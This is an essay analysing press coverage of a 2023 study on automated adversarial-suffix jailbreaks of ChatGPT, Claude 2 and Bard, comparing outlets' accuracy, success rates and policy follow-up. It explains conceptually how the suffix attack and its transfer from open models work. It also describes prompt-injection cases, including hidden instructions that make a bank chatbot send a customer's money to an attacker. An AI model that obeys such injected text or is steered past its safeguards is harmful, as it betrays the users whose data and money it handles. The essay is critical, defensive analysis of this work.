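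The report ends with Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told Metz that the work showed "the brittleness of the defenses we are building into these systems". Metz adds that Ovadya had helped test ChatGPT's underlying technology before its release. According to Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, he had been on GPT-4's red team, the group that looks for a product's weaknesses before launch, and already thought this kind of testing needed to go further.

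"Brittle" fits GPT-3.5, which refused nearly every forbidden request until the researchers added a suffix, but it doesn't fit Claude 2. Zou and colleagues had used the same word in their abstract to describe earlier jailbreaks, which they called "brittle in practice".

Both experts' institutions, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the Berkman Klein Center, reposted the remarks on their own websites under the Times's online headline.

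Nobody in the article doubts that the result is important. Metz could have reported some doubt from the researchers, who had written that releasing the attacks would do little direct harm for the time being. In December, Kolter told his audience that whether to care at all was "a very reasonable question to ask", since he could find much worse things on the internet than a guide to hotwiring a car. He thought people should care, but he had to argue for it. The Times article presented the result as important without including that argument.

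### Guardrails without an explanation

After the passage on Jha, Metz explains that neural networks learn by finding patterns in data, such as thousands of cat photos, and that language models do the same with text and sometimes invent facts. He recalls that testers had coaxed OpenAI's system into suggesting how to buy illegal firearms online. He writes that OpenAI "added guardrails" to prevent such things, but he does not explain how a chatbot comes to refuse a request.

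The article's most important point, that blocking one string does not stop the next, is hard to follow unless the reader knows how filters differ from safety training. A reader who pictures guardrails as a fence with holes in it would expect a company to be able to mend them. Kolter explained the weakness of the training in one sentence in December, when he said that developers had not erased the harmful knowledge and had "just kind of plastered over it".

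Nearly three years later, the newspaper published the explanation that its 2023 article lacked. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (Metz and Hsu, May 2026) opens with almost the same sentence about companies that spend months adding protections, then reports a new jailbreak that used poetry. The copy carried by The Star (2026) explains how safety training works, calls it only partly effective, and describes the monitoring of accounts separately. It also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who says of the company's several layers of protection that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That claim may be too reassuring, but the 2023 article did not give readers the information they needed to consider it.

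In the later article, the claim about who can break a chatbot is more modest. Fredrikson, who by then also headed a company that sells AI security, told Metz and Hsu that "determined individuals" can get past guardrails.

### The online and print headlines

The article's online and print headlines differ considerably. The online headline was *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots*. In print, the part of the article on page B3 ran under *Researchers Find A.I. Is Easy to Jailbreak*. Editors usually write a newspaper's headlines.

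The online headline is better. It names the kind of product, and "holes" suggests that the guardrails are damaged but otherwise intact. The print headline refers to AI in general instead of chatbots and presents the ease of jailbreaking as the main finding. Using an attack string is easy, but Zou and colleagues wrote that most earlier attempts to build this kind of attack had failed. Readers of the DAN stories already knew that jailbreaking could be easy. Automation and transfer, which were new, are in neither headline. The word "jailbreak" may also have puzzled readers, because Metz uses it only towards the end of the article and never defines it.

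Both versions repeat the phrase about an "increasingly unpredictable environment" in display type, so editors gave extra prominence to one of the claims with the least support in the paper. A later Times headline, *Researchers Say Guardrails Built Around A.I. Systems Are Not So Sturdy*, was more cautious, using "say" where the July print headline used "find". The Benton Institute (2023) listed the article in its daily digest in October 2023.

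### Problem, cause, blame and remedy

On Entman's four questions, Metz's article differs greatly from the DAN stories of the previous winter. The problem in those stories was that a chatbot could say something offensive to the person who provoked it, whereas in Metz's article it is that strangers could use chatbots to produce false and dangerous information on a large scale, which makes every reader a possible victim.

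The Times attributes the problem to weak guardrails and the free release of powerful models, and doesn't discuss how training works. It barely mentions the mischievous users who featured in the DAN coverage. Instead it holds the companies responsible as a group, and the placement of the paragraphs on open source implies that Meta is particularly responsible. The remedies it mentions are blocking individual strings, a general rethink by the industry and perhaps a law.

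On their website, Zou and colleagues asked people to take the weakness into account as they came to rely more on these models. Metz leaves out both this advice and the worry behind it, which was about models that act on their own. He comes closest in the background section, where he reports that testers found OpenAI's system could potentially hire a person to defeat an online Captcha test and lie about why it needed help. He uses this anecdote to show why OpenAI added guardrails and does not connect it with the new attack. This was probably his most serious omission, because a business deciding whether to let a chatbot read its email could have acted on the advice.

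### Corrections and criticism

There is no known correction to the article, and neither Carnegie Mellon's reprint nor the syndicated copy in Deccan Herald includes one. Kolter and Fredrikson are described as professors in print and in Deccan Herald, but as associate professors in the online text that the university reprinted. The Times probably changed the titles after it had sent the story out. There is no known published criticism of the article either, but that is only weak evidence that nobody objected to it.

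## Reports in The Register, Fortune and Wired

Metz's article in The New York Times did not include success rates, but The Register, an often mocking British technology news site, published them the same day. Fortune followed on 28 July with more numbers and advice for businesses, and around 1 August Wired reported on whether anyone could fix the flaw.

### Success rates under a joke headline

The Register reported that the attack worked 87.9 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 66 percent on PaLM 2, 53.6 percent on GPT-4 and 2.1 percent on Claude 2, so its readers could see that the chatbots had not all failed to the same degree. The mocking headline about "gibberish" may have led them to expect a light item about silly chatbots.

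On 31 July, about two hours after Bruce Schneier posted about the attack on his blog, Schneier on Security, a reader called Ted copied three of the numbers into the comments, with a link to The Register. Schneier's post now contains a fuller version of the same passage.

The passage is less reliable on where the attack strings came from. According to it, the researchers developed the strings on Vicuna and Llama 2, then found that some also worked on other models. But the strings that Zou and colleagues tried on the commercial chatbots were developed on Vicuna and Guanaco.

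Their own paper is also muddled on this point. They attribute the rates printed in The Register to suffixes built on two Vicuna models, but in their table, the better of the two Vicuna suffixes worked on 34.3 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and none to Claude 2. The higher rates also required the suffix built partly on Guanaco. A reporter would have had to compare the sentence with the table line by line to notice the discrepancy.

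The Register also reported that, according to Ted, a Google researcher acknowledged the claim but said Bard had not reproduced the paper's examples. Kolter replied that there was "some randomness involved".

Both of them could have been right. The best short suffix succeeded on 36.1 percent of requests to PaLM 2, Bard's model, but a request counted as a success if any of eight answers was harmful. The success rate for a single try could therefore have been anywhere from about 4.5 percent, if only one of the eight answers was harmful each time, to 36.1 percent, if all eight were. Zou and colleagues do not report that rate. Google had also seen the results in advance, so it may have blocked the published strings before anyone there tried them.

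### Fortune's advice to businesses

Jeremy Kahn covered the attack the next day in Eye on AI, the artificial intelligence newsletter of the business magazine Fortune. Some of his readers were presumably deciding whether to offer their customers a chatbot. He gave more numbers than the other reporters and drew the strongest conclusions.

Kahn wrote that the attack beat "pretty much every" model. That is true if a single harmful answer counts as beating a model. Zou and colleagues make the same point about Claude 2, on which the attack seldom worked but produced answers that the model otherwise never gave. If the attack has to succeed more often than not, it fell well short on Claude 2 and, by the figures in the table, narrowly short on GPT-4 and the older Claude. Kahn did report Claude 2's resistance, so his readers could qualify the claim themselves.

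He was wrong to describe the suffixes as "guaranteed" to work, because the program that finds them runs for a fixed number of rounds and its best string may still fail. In one experiment, the researchers ran it separately for each of 100 requests, with full access to the model they were attacking. It succeeded 99 times on Vicuna but only 56 times on Llama 2.

Kahn also misread the best-known figure for Llama 2. He presented 84 percent as an ensemble result, but it was the success rate of a single suffix on requests not used to build it.

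The mistake is easy to make. The column with the figure is headed "multiple Harmful Behaviors", which a hurried reader could take to mean several attacks at once. Oddly, a single shared suffix also did much better on Llama 2 than suffixes tailored to each request, and an ensemble would have explained the gap. The paper's introduction also gives 84 percent as the highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That figure probably does come from an ensemble, because no single string in the table got above 79.6 percent on either model.

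Although the word "guaranteed" exaggerates the attack, the mistake about Llama 2 makes it sound weaker than it was. An attacker using an ensemble has to keep trying strings until one works, but against Llama 2 an attacker could paste the same string after almost any request and expect it to work.

Kahn concluded that companies should slow down their commercial use of language models. Zou and colleagues had asked at the end of their paper whether such attacks "should limit the situations in which LLMs are applicable", but had not answered the question. Kahn worried about chatbots that serve the public and about digital assistants that carry out tasks online, which an attacker might hijack.

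Kahn's advice suits the assistants much better than the chatbots. A customer who pastes a strange string into a shop's chatbot and gets an offensive joke has, at worst, embarrassed the shop. An assistant that can read and send email could leak its owner's private messages. The experiments did not test that risk, because every forbidden request came from the person typing. A business that followed the advice strictly would have given up some harmless uses along with the risky ones, although in July 2023 few companies could have told them apart.

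The newsletter covered the subject again in February 2025, in *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025). According to the headline, hackers called the models "still alarmingly easy to attack".

### Wired and "No One Knows How to Stop It"

Will Knight's report for Wired circulated under two headlines. One referred to a new attack on "Major AI Chatbots", and the other mentioned only ChatGPT. Both ended by saying that no one knew how to stop it. Bjarnason (2023), in *A New Attack Impacts ChatGPT*, linked to the ChatGPT version on 2 August.

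The narrower version fits the evidence better because the attack was far more effective against GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, than against Claude 2, which was also a major chatbot. An editor probably chose the name ChatGPT because more people knew it.

Knight wrote that the companies had blocked the published strings, so the rest of the headline is accurate only if "it" means the method of producing strings. He also reported that Kolter had supplied new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and quoted Kolter saying much the same as the headline: "We just don't know how to make them secure."

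It is also more careful than it sounds, because it does not rule out a later fix. Schneier went further on 31 July, when he wrote that he did not think it would "ever be possible to fully secure LLMs against this kind of attack".

The headline and the report differ more on how much the attack mattered. Knight wrote that the answers the researchers had obtained were fairly generic and did not seem harmful, whereas someone who saw only the headline would have imagined an emergency. Knight then explained why the attack might matter later, using Fredrikson's example of a bot that takes actions on the web, which an attacker could goad into doing something harmful. Metz had left out this risk, which was the researchers' main worry.

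Knight described the flaw as "a more fundamental weakness" that a few simple rules could not cover up. Zou and colleagues give this view some support. They cite a conjecture by other researchers that if training makes bad behaviour less likely without removing it, some prompt will always be able to bring it back. They call their results "consistent with this conjecture" but do not claim to have confirmed it. One string could work on models from several companies, which also suggests a common cause. Claude 2's results fit this explanation less well, unless Zou and colleagues were right that a closer copy of Claude would have produced stronger attacks.

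Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Knight he was very surprised that strings developed on an open model worked so well on closed ones, though not that such attacks existed, since they affect most kinds of machine learning. He suspected the strings carried over because all the models had learned from much the same text, as only so much of it exists. He also thought that training with human feedback might not change a model's behaviour very much. By December, Kolter had come to agree about the shared text.

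The companies said slightly more to Wired than they had to the Times. TechRadar's *AI chatbots like ChatGPT could be security nightmares* quotes Sellitto's reply for Anthropic as "experimenting with ways to strengthen base model guardrails". He at least specified that he meant guardrails in the model itself, not a filter around it.

Knight also wrote that a powerful Meta model had leaked in May. Other accounts put the leak in March, soon after Meta first offered the model to approved researchers. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, but it understates by two months how long outsiders had already had the model.

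### Narayanan's case for protecting the targets

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, thought that people would misuse language models whatever the developers did, Wired reported. He hoped the attack would persuade safety researchers to spend less effort on "aligning" models (training them to refuse) and more on protecting the systems that misusers would attack, such as social networks.

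This argument can sound like giving up when it gets only a couple of sentences near the end of a news report. Narayanan made it at length four months later, on 1 December 2023, in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter he wrote with Sayash Kapoor of Princeton. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, which he wrote with Kapoor and Lazar, divides users by what they want and what they can afford.

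Most users want nothing harmful, and safety training has worked very well for them. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would produce bigoted text if someone merely typed "Two Muslims walked into a". Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a model called Galactica and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Narayanan and colleagues think no company could have sold the public a chatbot that behaved this way, and that safety training largely solved the problem.

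They consider the same training useless against a determined attacker with some money. A government can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group can pay someone to remove an open model's tendency to refuse, and anyone can already download models altered this way, so breaking ChatGPT's guardrails gives these attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

That leaves people like a teenager who wants a chatbot to write bullying messages. They use a finished product and have neither the time nor the skill to modify a model. The company that runs the product can watch for misuse and close accounts. Narayanan and colleagues say a company can also "easily scan for" nonsense strings.

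Zou and colleagues had little faith in such detectors, but they were thinking of an attacker who knows how a detector works and may well find a string that gets past it. A teenager who copies a string from a newspaper will not find one. The detector also doesn't have to work instantly or every time, because a company that finds the string in its records a day later can still suspend the account.

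In the essay, Narayanan and colleagues also criticize a "genre of misguided research and journalism" that ignores the difference between accidents and deliberate misuse. They find it silly to hold a developer responsible when a chatbot insults a user who has tricked it into doing so. The same complaint could be made about the DAN stories and about Metz's bomb tutorial, since a user would have to enter the computed suffix deliberately.

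They apply the argument only to some products. They compare safety training in a chatbot that only writes text to social media moderation, where each failure usually does little harm and everybody expects some failures. For a chatbot connected to a person's email, they compare it to software security, where one failure can be a disaster. They write that relying on safety training as the main defence in that case is "extremely dubious", because an attacker could take over the chatbot with a malicious email. They also say the comparison with moderation may stop working as AI systems gain more autonomy.

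Narayanan and Kapoor took the argument further in March 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment, can read like an ordinary email about a deadline or an invoice. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses do better because they operate where the attack arrives. On this view, even guardrails that no jailbreak could bypass would not stop most misuse.

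Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anybody does with them and which a model should always refuse to produce. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, builds on that kind of case. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes judgement in each case. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept most of this, since they say that training models to refuse is not useless, and they differ from the reply largely on where to look first.

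Narayanan and colleagues argue that scammers and propagandists do not need the best models and that governments can build their own. This argument is harder to apply to a small group that might have a plan only the best commercial model could help with, but could not train such a model itself. That model's guardrails could be a real obstacle to the group. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the information is already on the internet and that the difficult part is the laboratory work. They also concede that AI could help with that work, so their answer depends on how much a model can help, which can vary between models.

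Protecting the targets also costs money, and most of the people who pay don't sell chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor admit this. They think developers should bear some of the cost, but that the law has no way to make them. They suggest that everyone is more comfortable believing that safety is in the model, because then a company is liable when its guardrails fail and not otherwise. Reporters in July mostly shared that belief. Metz, for example, treated the guardrails as the place where the harm had to be stopped, which made the companies that built them the obvious ones to blame.

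### What the reports made of open models

The attack became public during a debate over whether companies should let anyone download their models, and both sides could use it. Opponents of open models could point out that the researchers had needed them to build the strings. Supporters could reply that the researchers had also needed them to discover that the closed models were weak.

Metz compared the quarrel with the much older one over whether to "let everyone see computer code and collectively fix it", and predicted that the attack would make the quarrel more contentious. The comparison is too favourable to Meta. When volunteers fix a fault in ordinary open software, users can install the repaired version. But releasing a safer version of an open-weight model does not change the copies people have already downloaded, and an attacker will keep using the old one.

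Kahn took a more practical view and saw the attack as especially bad news for companies that wanted to build products on open models, since it works best when the attacker has the model's parameters. The measurements support this view, because a single suffix succeeded far more often on Vicuna and Llama 2 than any short suffix did on a commercial model. But the researchers tested those open models without any filter, and a company building on one can add its own. It can also keep its choice of model secret, though that protection is fragile.

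In Wired, Solar-Lezama told Knight that the study showed how important open models are for the independent study of AI. Knight then mentioned the leaked Meta model and outside researchers' use of it.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers replied to critics that openness had let them find the flaw. This is true, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks closed models are safe because nobody has broken them. But it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a criminal could use the same open models to exploit the weakness. The reply is convincing only if researchers who find flaws this way help defenders more than they help attackers. Schneier thought they did. In July 2023 there was little evidence either way, since the companies' known response was to block the strings they had seen.

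Narayanan also favored openness. In a Science article described in Princeton Engineering's *For AI, secrecy often doesn't improve security*, he, Kapoor and others warned that limiting access to models would probably do more harm than good, partly by keeping engineers from improving and adapting them. He and Kapoor acknowledge one advantage of closed models, which is that the company running them can see what people ask and later catch those who misuse them, while nobody can do this when a model runs on a user's own computer.

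They propose judging each release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. They rate the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for creating nonconsensual sexual images. By that standard, the July attack would count against Meta's release of Llama 2 only if Llama 2 had made the commercial chatbots easier to break, and Zou and colleagues report no test of that.

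## How other outlets retold the story in late July and August 2023

Starting on 28 July, the day after Metz's article, many other outlets took the story from the first reports or from one another. Most used the same few quotations and company statements, and small changes accumulated as outlets repeated the story.

### From Insider to The Hill

Business Insider's *AI researchers say they've found 'virtually unlimited' ways to bypass Bard and ChatGPT's safety rules* (2023) was one of the first retellings, published when the site was called Insider. The report is short and mostly accurate. It gives no success rates but includes the researchers' view that a complete fix was uncertain. Google and Anthropic gave Insider statements that other outlets then reused. The report also mentions that users had enjoyed getting past the rules of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing when those products first came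 out.

Tech.co, a business technology site, based its story on Insider's and credited it. Tech.co's *"Virtually Unlimited" Ways to Dodge AI Safety Guardrails* included Bing among the chatbots the researchers had jailbroken, although Bing was not in their test of commercial models. It also described the attack as wearing the chatbot down until the AI "will eventually give in", when in fact a computed suffix either works from the first words of the answer or fails.

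*Researchers uncover surprising method to hack the guardrails of LLMs* (Sjouwerman, 2023), a post on the blog of the security company KnowBe4, also listed Bing Chat among the chatbots tested. It said the method was effective on all of them, including Claude 2. The test did not include Bing Chat, and Claude 2 complied with about 2 percent of the requests.

The Hill, a political newspaper in Washington, also took a company statement from Insider. As it circulated on 30 July, The Hill's *Researchers find multiple ways to bypass AI chatbot safety rules* (2023) named the wrong maker for two of the three main chatbots, crediting Claude to OpenAI and Bard to Microsoft. It also called Anthropic an "OpenAI developer". Insider had all of this right. The Hill's article doesn't mention Google, which makes Bard.

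But The Hill also quoted the researchers' main worry, which Metz had left out, about models that people use "in more autonomous fashion", and it mentioned the ethics statement in which they defended publication. The writer had evidently read the researchers' own text as well as Insider.

Outlets also strengthened another claim from that text. Zou and colleagues wrote on their website that companies can "often easily" patch hand-written jailbreaks. The Hill dropped the "often". The Decoder's *Researchers uncover automated jailbreak attacks on LLMs like ChatGPT or Bard*, a two-paragraph summary on a site about AI, changed it to "usually". DailyAI's *New study reveals how easy it is to 'jailbreak' public AI models* (2023), which also reused the company statements from Insider, made the strongest claim, that modern guardrails had made simple hand-written jailbreaks "pretty much useless". Making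 the old jailbreaks sound easier to fix made the new one bigger news. But users had been replacing blocked prompts with new ones for months, and the researchers themselves had got many failed attempts on GPT-3.5 to work with a few seconds of rewording.

### One interview with Aviv Ovadya

Metz ended his report with Aviv Ovadya's remark about "the brittleness of the defenses". Diaz put the remark near the top of *How researchers broke ChatGPT and what it could mean for future AI development*, published on the technology site ZDNet. TechRadar's *Researchers prove ChatGPT and other big bots can - and will - go to the dark side* put it under the subheading "If it's that easy ...". Both outlets credited the Times, and neither interviewed Ovadya or any other outside expert.

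Both also left out that Ovadya had helped test ChatGPT's underlying technology before its release, as did the Berkman Klein Center when it reposted the remark. That experience was a good reason to listen to him, and readers might also have wanted to know about his connection with OpenAI. Someone who saw the quotation in all four places might have thought that several experts had said the same thing, when it all came from Ovadya's comment to a single reporter.

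Diaz also took her quotations of Fredrikson and Kolter from the Times, and moving one of them changed its meaning. In Metz's report, Fredrikson's remark that people can use chatbots to spread disinformation followed a passage on how language models make things up. Diaz put it right after her explanation of the attack, where it reads like one of the attack's results.

The explanation was that the extra characters work as a "disguise" that keeps the guardrails and the content filter from recognising the request, which is easy to picture but wrong. The forbidden request stays in plain English before the suffix, where a filter can still read it, and the suffix acts on the model itself. Readers who believed the explanation would expect a better filter to recognise the disguised request.

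TechRadar described the same disguise, and its account of the experiment follows Diaz's almost sentence by sentence. The account probably came from ZDNet, although TechRadar named only the Times. eDiscovery Today, a blog about electronic evidence, repeated much of Diaz's text on 1 August in *Adversarial Attacks Used to Break ChatGPT, Bard and Claude* (2023) and credited her. The blogger called Diaz's article perhaps the most detailed he had read about people tricking chatbots, though it gives no success rates.

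Information Age did better by reading the paper. It explained that the attack gets around the tuning that teaches a model to refuse, and that once the model begins its answer with something like "sure, here", it tends to continue. Like the researchers, it used "brittle" to describe the older jailbreaks.

### Credit for the story

By early August some outlets were crediting Wired instead of the Times. Fast Company, in *Computer scientists claim to have discovered 'unlimited' ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*, named Will Knight of Wired as the reporter "who first reported on the vulnerability". Metz had reported it in the Times days earlier, and The Register had published *You can make top LLMs break their own rules with gibberish* on the same day as Metz's article. Knight had not claimed to be first, and wrote in Wired that the researchers had shown their result "last week".

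TechRadar's second article also relied on Wired. It did not mention the Times, which was the source of the Ovadya quotation in TechRadar's first article. Wired's reporting was better than most of the retellings, but it still gave no success rates.

Fast Company did some reporting of its own, asking OpenAI whether the findings surprised it and whether it already knew of the weakness. OpenAI did not answer these questions. It sent a statement that shares a long phrase, about "a general and agile way to fix model weaknesses", with the one it gave Wired.

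Fast Company also made the attack sound broader than it was, writing that the researchers found it "quite transferable" to any publicly released language model. The researchers used the phrase "quite transferable," but Fast Company added "any," which wrongly included Claude 2, a publicly released model.

### Twelve outlets compared

SC Media, a publication for security professionals, interviewed outside experts, as the Times and Wired did. The table compares its article with twelve others, two of them from TechRadar. It includes only the articles found, which may not represent all the coverage. "No" means the article leaves the point out, and a dash means no such passage is known.

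| Outlet | Success rates given | Claude 2's resistance mentioned | Blocking of published strings mentioned | Mildness of outputs mentioned | Outside expert interviewed afresh | Claim that no fix exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz, The New York Times | No | No | Says companies could block them | No | Two | "No known way" to stop all such attacks |
| The Register | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
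| Fortune | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Wired | No | No | Yes | Yes | Two | "No way that we know of" (Kolter) |
| The Hill | No | No | No | No | No | No, only "more difficult than initially believed" |
| Diaz, ZDNet | No | No | No | No | No, reuses Ovadya | "No obvious solution" (Kolter, from the Times) |
| TechRadar, first article | No | No | No | No | No, reuses Ovadya | No |
| TechRadar, second article | No | No | Yes | No | No | "No way that we know of" (Kolter, from Wired) |
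| Popular Science | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A complete fix may not be possible |
| SC Media | Yes | Yes, but as "Claude" | Says many may no longer work | No | Two | An open question |
| The Decoder | No | No | No | No | No | Complete prevention may not be possible |
| Fast Company | No | No | Yes | No | No | "Seemingly no fix is on the horizon" |
| Information Age | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

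The four outlets that gave success rates were also the only four that mentioned Claude 2, which is unsurprising because its 2.1 percent rate stands out in a list of much higher numbers. It was the one good result for the companies, and the other outlets left it out. Only Wired said that the chatbots' answers were mild, and it gave no rates, so no article in the table is known to have reported both how often the attack worked and how little harm the answers would do.

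These outlets were more careful about whether the problem could be fixed than they were in the rest of their coverage. None is known to have called a fix impossible, and most of the pessimism came from the researchers' own words. Popular Science, after one careful sentence, added that if the researchers were right, AI would probably go on producing unsavoury content "for the next few decades". The paper does not support a forecast that long. Tech.co, which is not in the table, wrote that guardrails "have been proven not to work", which was not true of Claude 2.

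Popular Science printed a success rate but misdescribed it, writing that a suffix that worked on two Vicuna models would transfer to GPT-3.5 "87.9 percent of the time". The paper's loose wording made the error easy. The figure is an ensemble result, which counts a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. The best short suffix worked on fewer than half of the requests.

SC Media gave a single figure of "up to 84%" for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which hid the large gap between them. It also wrote "Claude" where the paper has Claude 2, so its readers did not learn that the ensemble attack worked on 47.9 percent of requests to the older Claude.

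SC Media's interviews were more useful than its numbers. Dan McInerney of Protect AI, an AI security start-up, called guardrails on sensitive questions "almost pointless" because people get around them so easily. He added that anyone who wanted to learn to build a bomb could do so fairly easily anyway, which is close to the missing point about mild outputs. Protect AI had a commercial interest in the subject, and SC Media reported that the company had just raised $35 million.

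Google also told SC Media more than it had told the Times. A spokesperson said the company was improving a "Bard Safety Classifier", which sounds like a filter, and also training the model to resist malicious prompts. Most reports treated these two guardrails as one. The statement ended with the same puzzling sentence about guardrails "like the ones posited by this research" that Google had given to the Times, Insider and Wired.

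### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and stolen data

Sjouwerman called the attack a "new prompt injection method", and SC Media used "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" almost interchangeably. The companies were no clearer. Google told SC Media that it was getting better at detecting "prompt injection attacks". Anthropic told Wired about making models more resistant to "prompt injection and other adversarial 'jailbreaking' measures". Insider paraphrased what seems to be the same Anthropic statement but mentioned only jailbreaking, which was more accurate, though perhaps not intentionally so.

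Prompt injection is quite different from the July experiments, which involved no third party's text and nobody's private data. In March 2023, Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* described a demonstration in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page the user has open, and Bing Chat then tries to get personal information from the user.

The danger grows once a chatbot can access someone's accounts. Dow Jones' *With AI, Hackers Can Simply Talk Computers Into Misbehaving* (2023) reported on 15 August that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had used plain English, without a computed suffix, to get ChatGPT to read his email, summarise it and post the result online.

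In its second article, TechRadar presented the July attack as a reason for readers to be careful about what they typed into chatbots, because an attacker with the right string could "smash and grab your information". The advice may be sensible for other reasons, but the experiments don't support this claim. A suffix changes the model's answer to the person who typed it and doesn't give that person access to anyone else's conversations.

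The idea may have come from Wired, TechRadar's main source. Knight began by listing things developers try to stop chatbots from producing, including "personal information", and wrote that the attack could defy "all of these defenses". Emily Hill, in *Adversarial Attacks Exploit AI Chatbots* for the National CIO Review, then listed personal information among the things the attack could produce. Knight presumably meant facts about people that a model had learned in training, not a reader's own chat history.

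A reader of Schneier's blog raised a more realistic concern, that spies or disgruntled employees might use the method on a private model that a company had trained on its internal systems. A jailbreak could then let them steal company secrets, because the model would contain them.

TechTarget's *Researchers bust ChatGPT guardrails, question gen AI safety* quoted Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner, who said that organisations "don't worry much" about employees learning to make bombs, but that the attack reminded them that guardrails can always fail. She then raised a fair question that was unrelated to the attack, asking how a company that shared its data with an unfamiliar model could know that the model was not stealing it.

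The mix-up could lead a company to choose the wrong fix. To protect its email, the company would have to limit what the chatbot can read and where it can send information.

### What Willison and Schneier added

Willison tried the attack himself, which few reporters did. On 27 July he successfully sent one of the published strings to ChatGPT using his own software. He also called the attack jailbreaking, as one would expect from the person who coined the term "prompt injection".

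When TechRadar's first writer tried some of the examples on ChatGPT, she got only an error message and concluded that an attacker needs specific strings of nonsense. More likely, OpenAI had blocked the published strings by then. Willison's software may also have connected to the developer version of the model, which the researchers had warned could behave differently from the public page. Both writers made only a few informal attempts, and neither reported a success rate.

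Bruce Schneier's post on Schneier on Security, *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, was better than its title. He specified that his example worked on GPT-3.5, while most outlets just wrote "ChatGPT", and he distinguished blocking that string from fixing the general weakness. He also thought it fairly likely that building the strings on a more powerful open model would make them more reliable, a possibility the other retellings had missed.

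The title of Schneier's post is harder to defend, because the post is about a user who asks for a bomb tutorial, not about prompt injection. The method might also work for prompt injection, since an attacker could hide a computed string in a web page. Schneier added the success rates in an update, so his first readers saw the alarming conclusion without the low rate for Claude 2.

Some of those readers were less alarmed than he was. One pointed out that bomb instructions were available in libraries, and that a chatbot's version might well produce a dud or blow up the person making it. Another was surprised that chatbots did not reject obvious garbage. An anonymous reader suggested that if a program could produce the strings, the companies could feed them to a filter. Zou and colleagues expected attackers to learn to fool such filters.

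## What the public and policymakers took from the story

In Metz's article, Somesh Jha said that governments might legislate if people kept finding weaknesses like this one. Over the next few months, politicians and officials in the United States and Britain held hearings, published warnings and called for tests of AI models. There is little evidence that the July coverage contributed to these actions.

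The best evidence that the coverage reached policymakers would be a policy document that cites it, because someone who worked on the document must have read a news report and found it useful. A citation of the paper alone shows that the research reached policymakers, but they may have found it without reporters' help. Officials who only made the same point as the reports may have got it from one of the many people who had made it earlier.

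Timing alone is almost no evidence that the paper prompted an event, since AI was in the news nearly every week in 2023. Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI announced a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, the same week the paper came out, and the Center for AI Safety covered both in one newsletter. But four companies are very unlikely to have set up the forum in response to research that was a few days old.

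### What senators already wanted

Seven AI companies announced voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 21 July, six days before the paper came out. On 25 July, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he noted that red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, was prominent in the commitments. He wanted Congress to go further and require every new model to pass safety tests before release. He thought it natural for outsiders and the government to lead some of the testing. He also warned that bad actors could repurpose open-source models if these became powerful enough.

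Senators had therefore heard about two of the main subjects of Metz's article, weak safeguards and open models, two days before it appeared.

Zou and colleagues told Anthropic about their attack earlier in the week of publication, so people at the company may have known about it when Amodei testified. He did not mention it in his written testimony. He did say that Anthropic's safety measures were "still far from perfect", but if he was thinking of the attack, he had heard about it from the researchers, not the press.

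Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, supported testing just as strongly. He proposed licences for companies that do high-risk AI work, audits by "objective third parties" and a new regulatory agency, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He welcomed the White House commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

The same record shows how quickly a news story can reach Congress. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, submitted a Wall Street Journal article from the day before about the toll on the people who had cleaned up ChatGPT. This shows that he or his staff had noticed the article, but not that it changed his mind. No similar evidence is known for the jailbreak reports.

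A politician's call for "guardrails" in August 2023 is not evidence that they had heard of the attack, because politicians were already using the word, often to mean something else. Amy Klobuchar told the hearing that she was excited about what Congress could do "to put in guardrails", by which she meant laws. Amodei used the word for protections against misuse of a model, which is closer to the press's meaning.

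### The British warning about prompt injection

On 30 August the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, published two blog posts on the risks of language models. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R called prompt injection "one of the most widely reported weaknesses" in current models. That sounds like a response to the news, especially since several outlets had called the July attack a prompt injection in August.

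Martin R, however, cited neither the jailbreak paper nor any report on it. One of his examples was Willison's February account of Bing questioning its own existence. Another was MathGPT, a program that turned plain-language questions into computer code and ran it. A security researcher had used this to get into the machine behind the program and take a secret key. Martin R did know some of the technical literature, since he linked to academic research on corrupting a model's training data. Nicholas Carlini, who led that research, became a co-author of the jailbreak paper that December.

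He made the same mistake as the reporters when he defined prompt injection as user input that makes a model behave in an unintended way, such as by producing offensive content. That definition covers DAN and almost every other jailbreak.

David C's companion post, *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, gave a proper example of prompt injection, using an imagined bank with a chatbot that can handle customers' money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with instructions hidden in the reference line. When the customer asks whether she is spending more this month, the chatbot reads the instructions and sends her money to the attacker. David C wrote that this weakness might be inherent in the technology and that there were "no surefire mitigations" yet.

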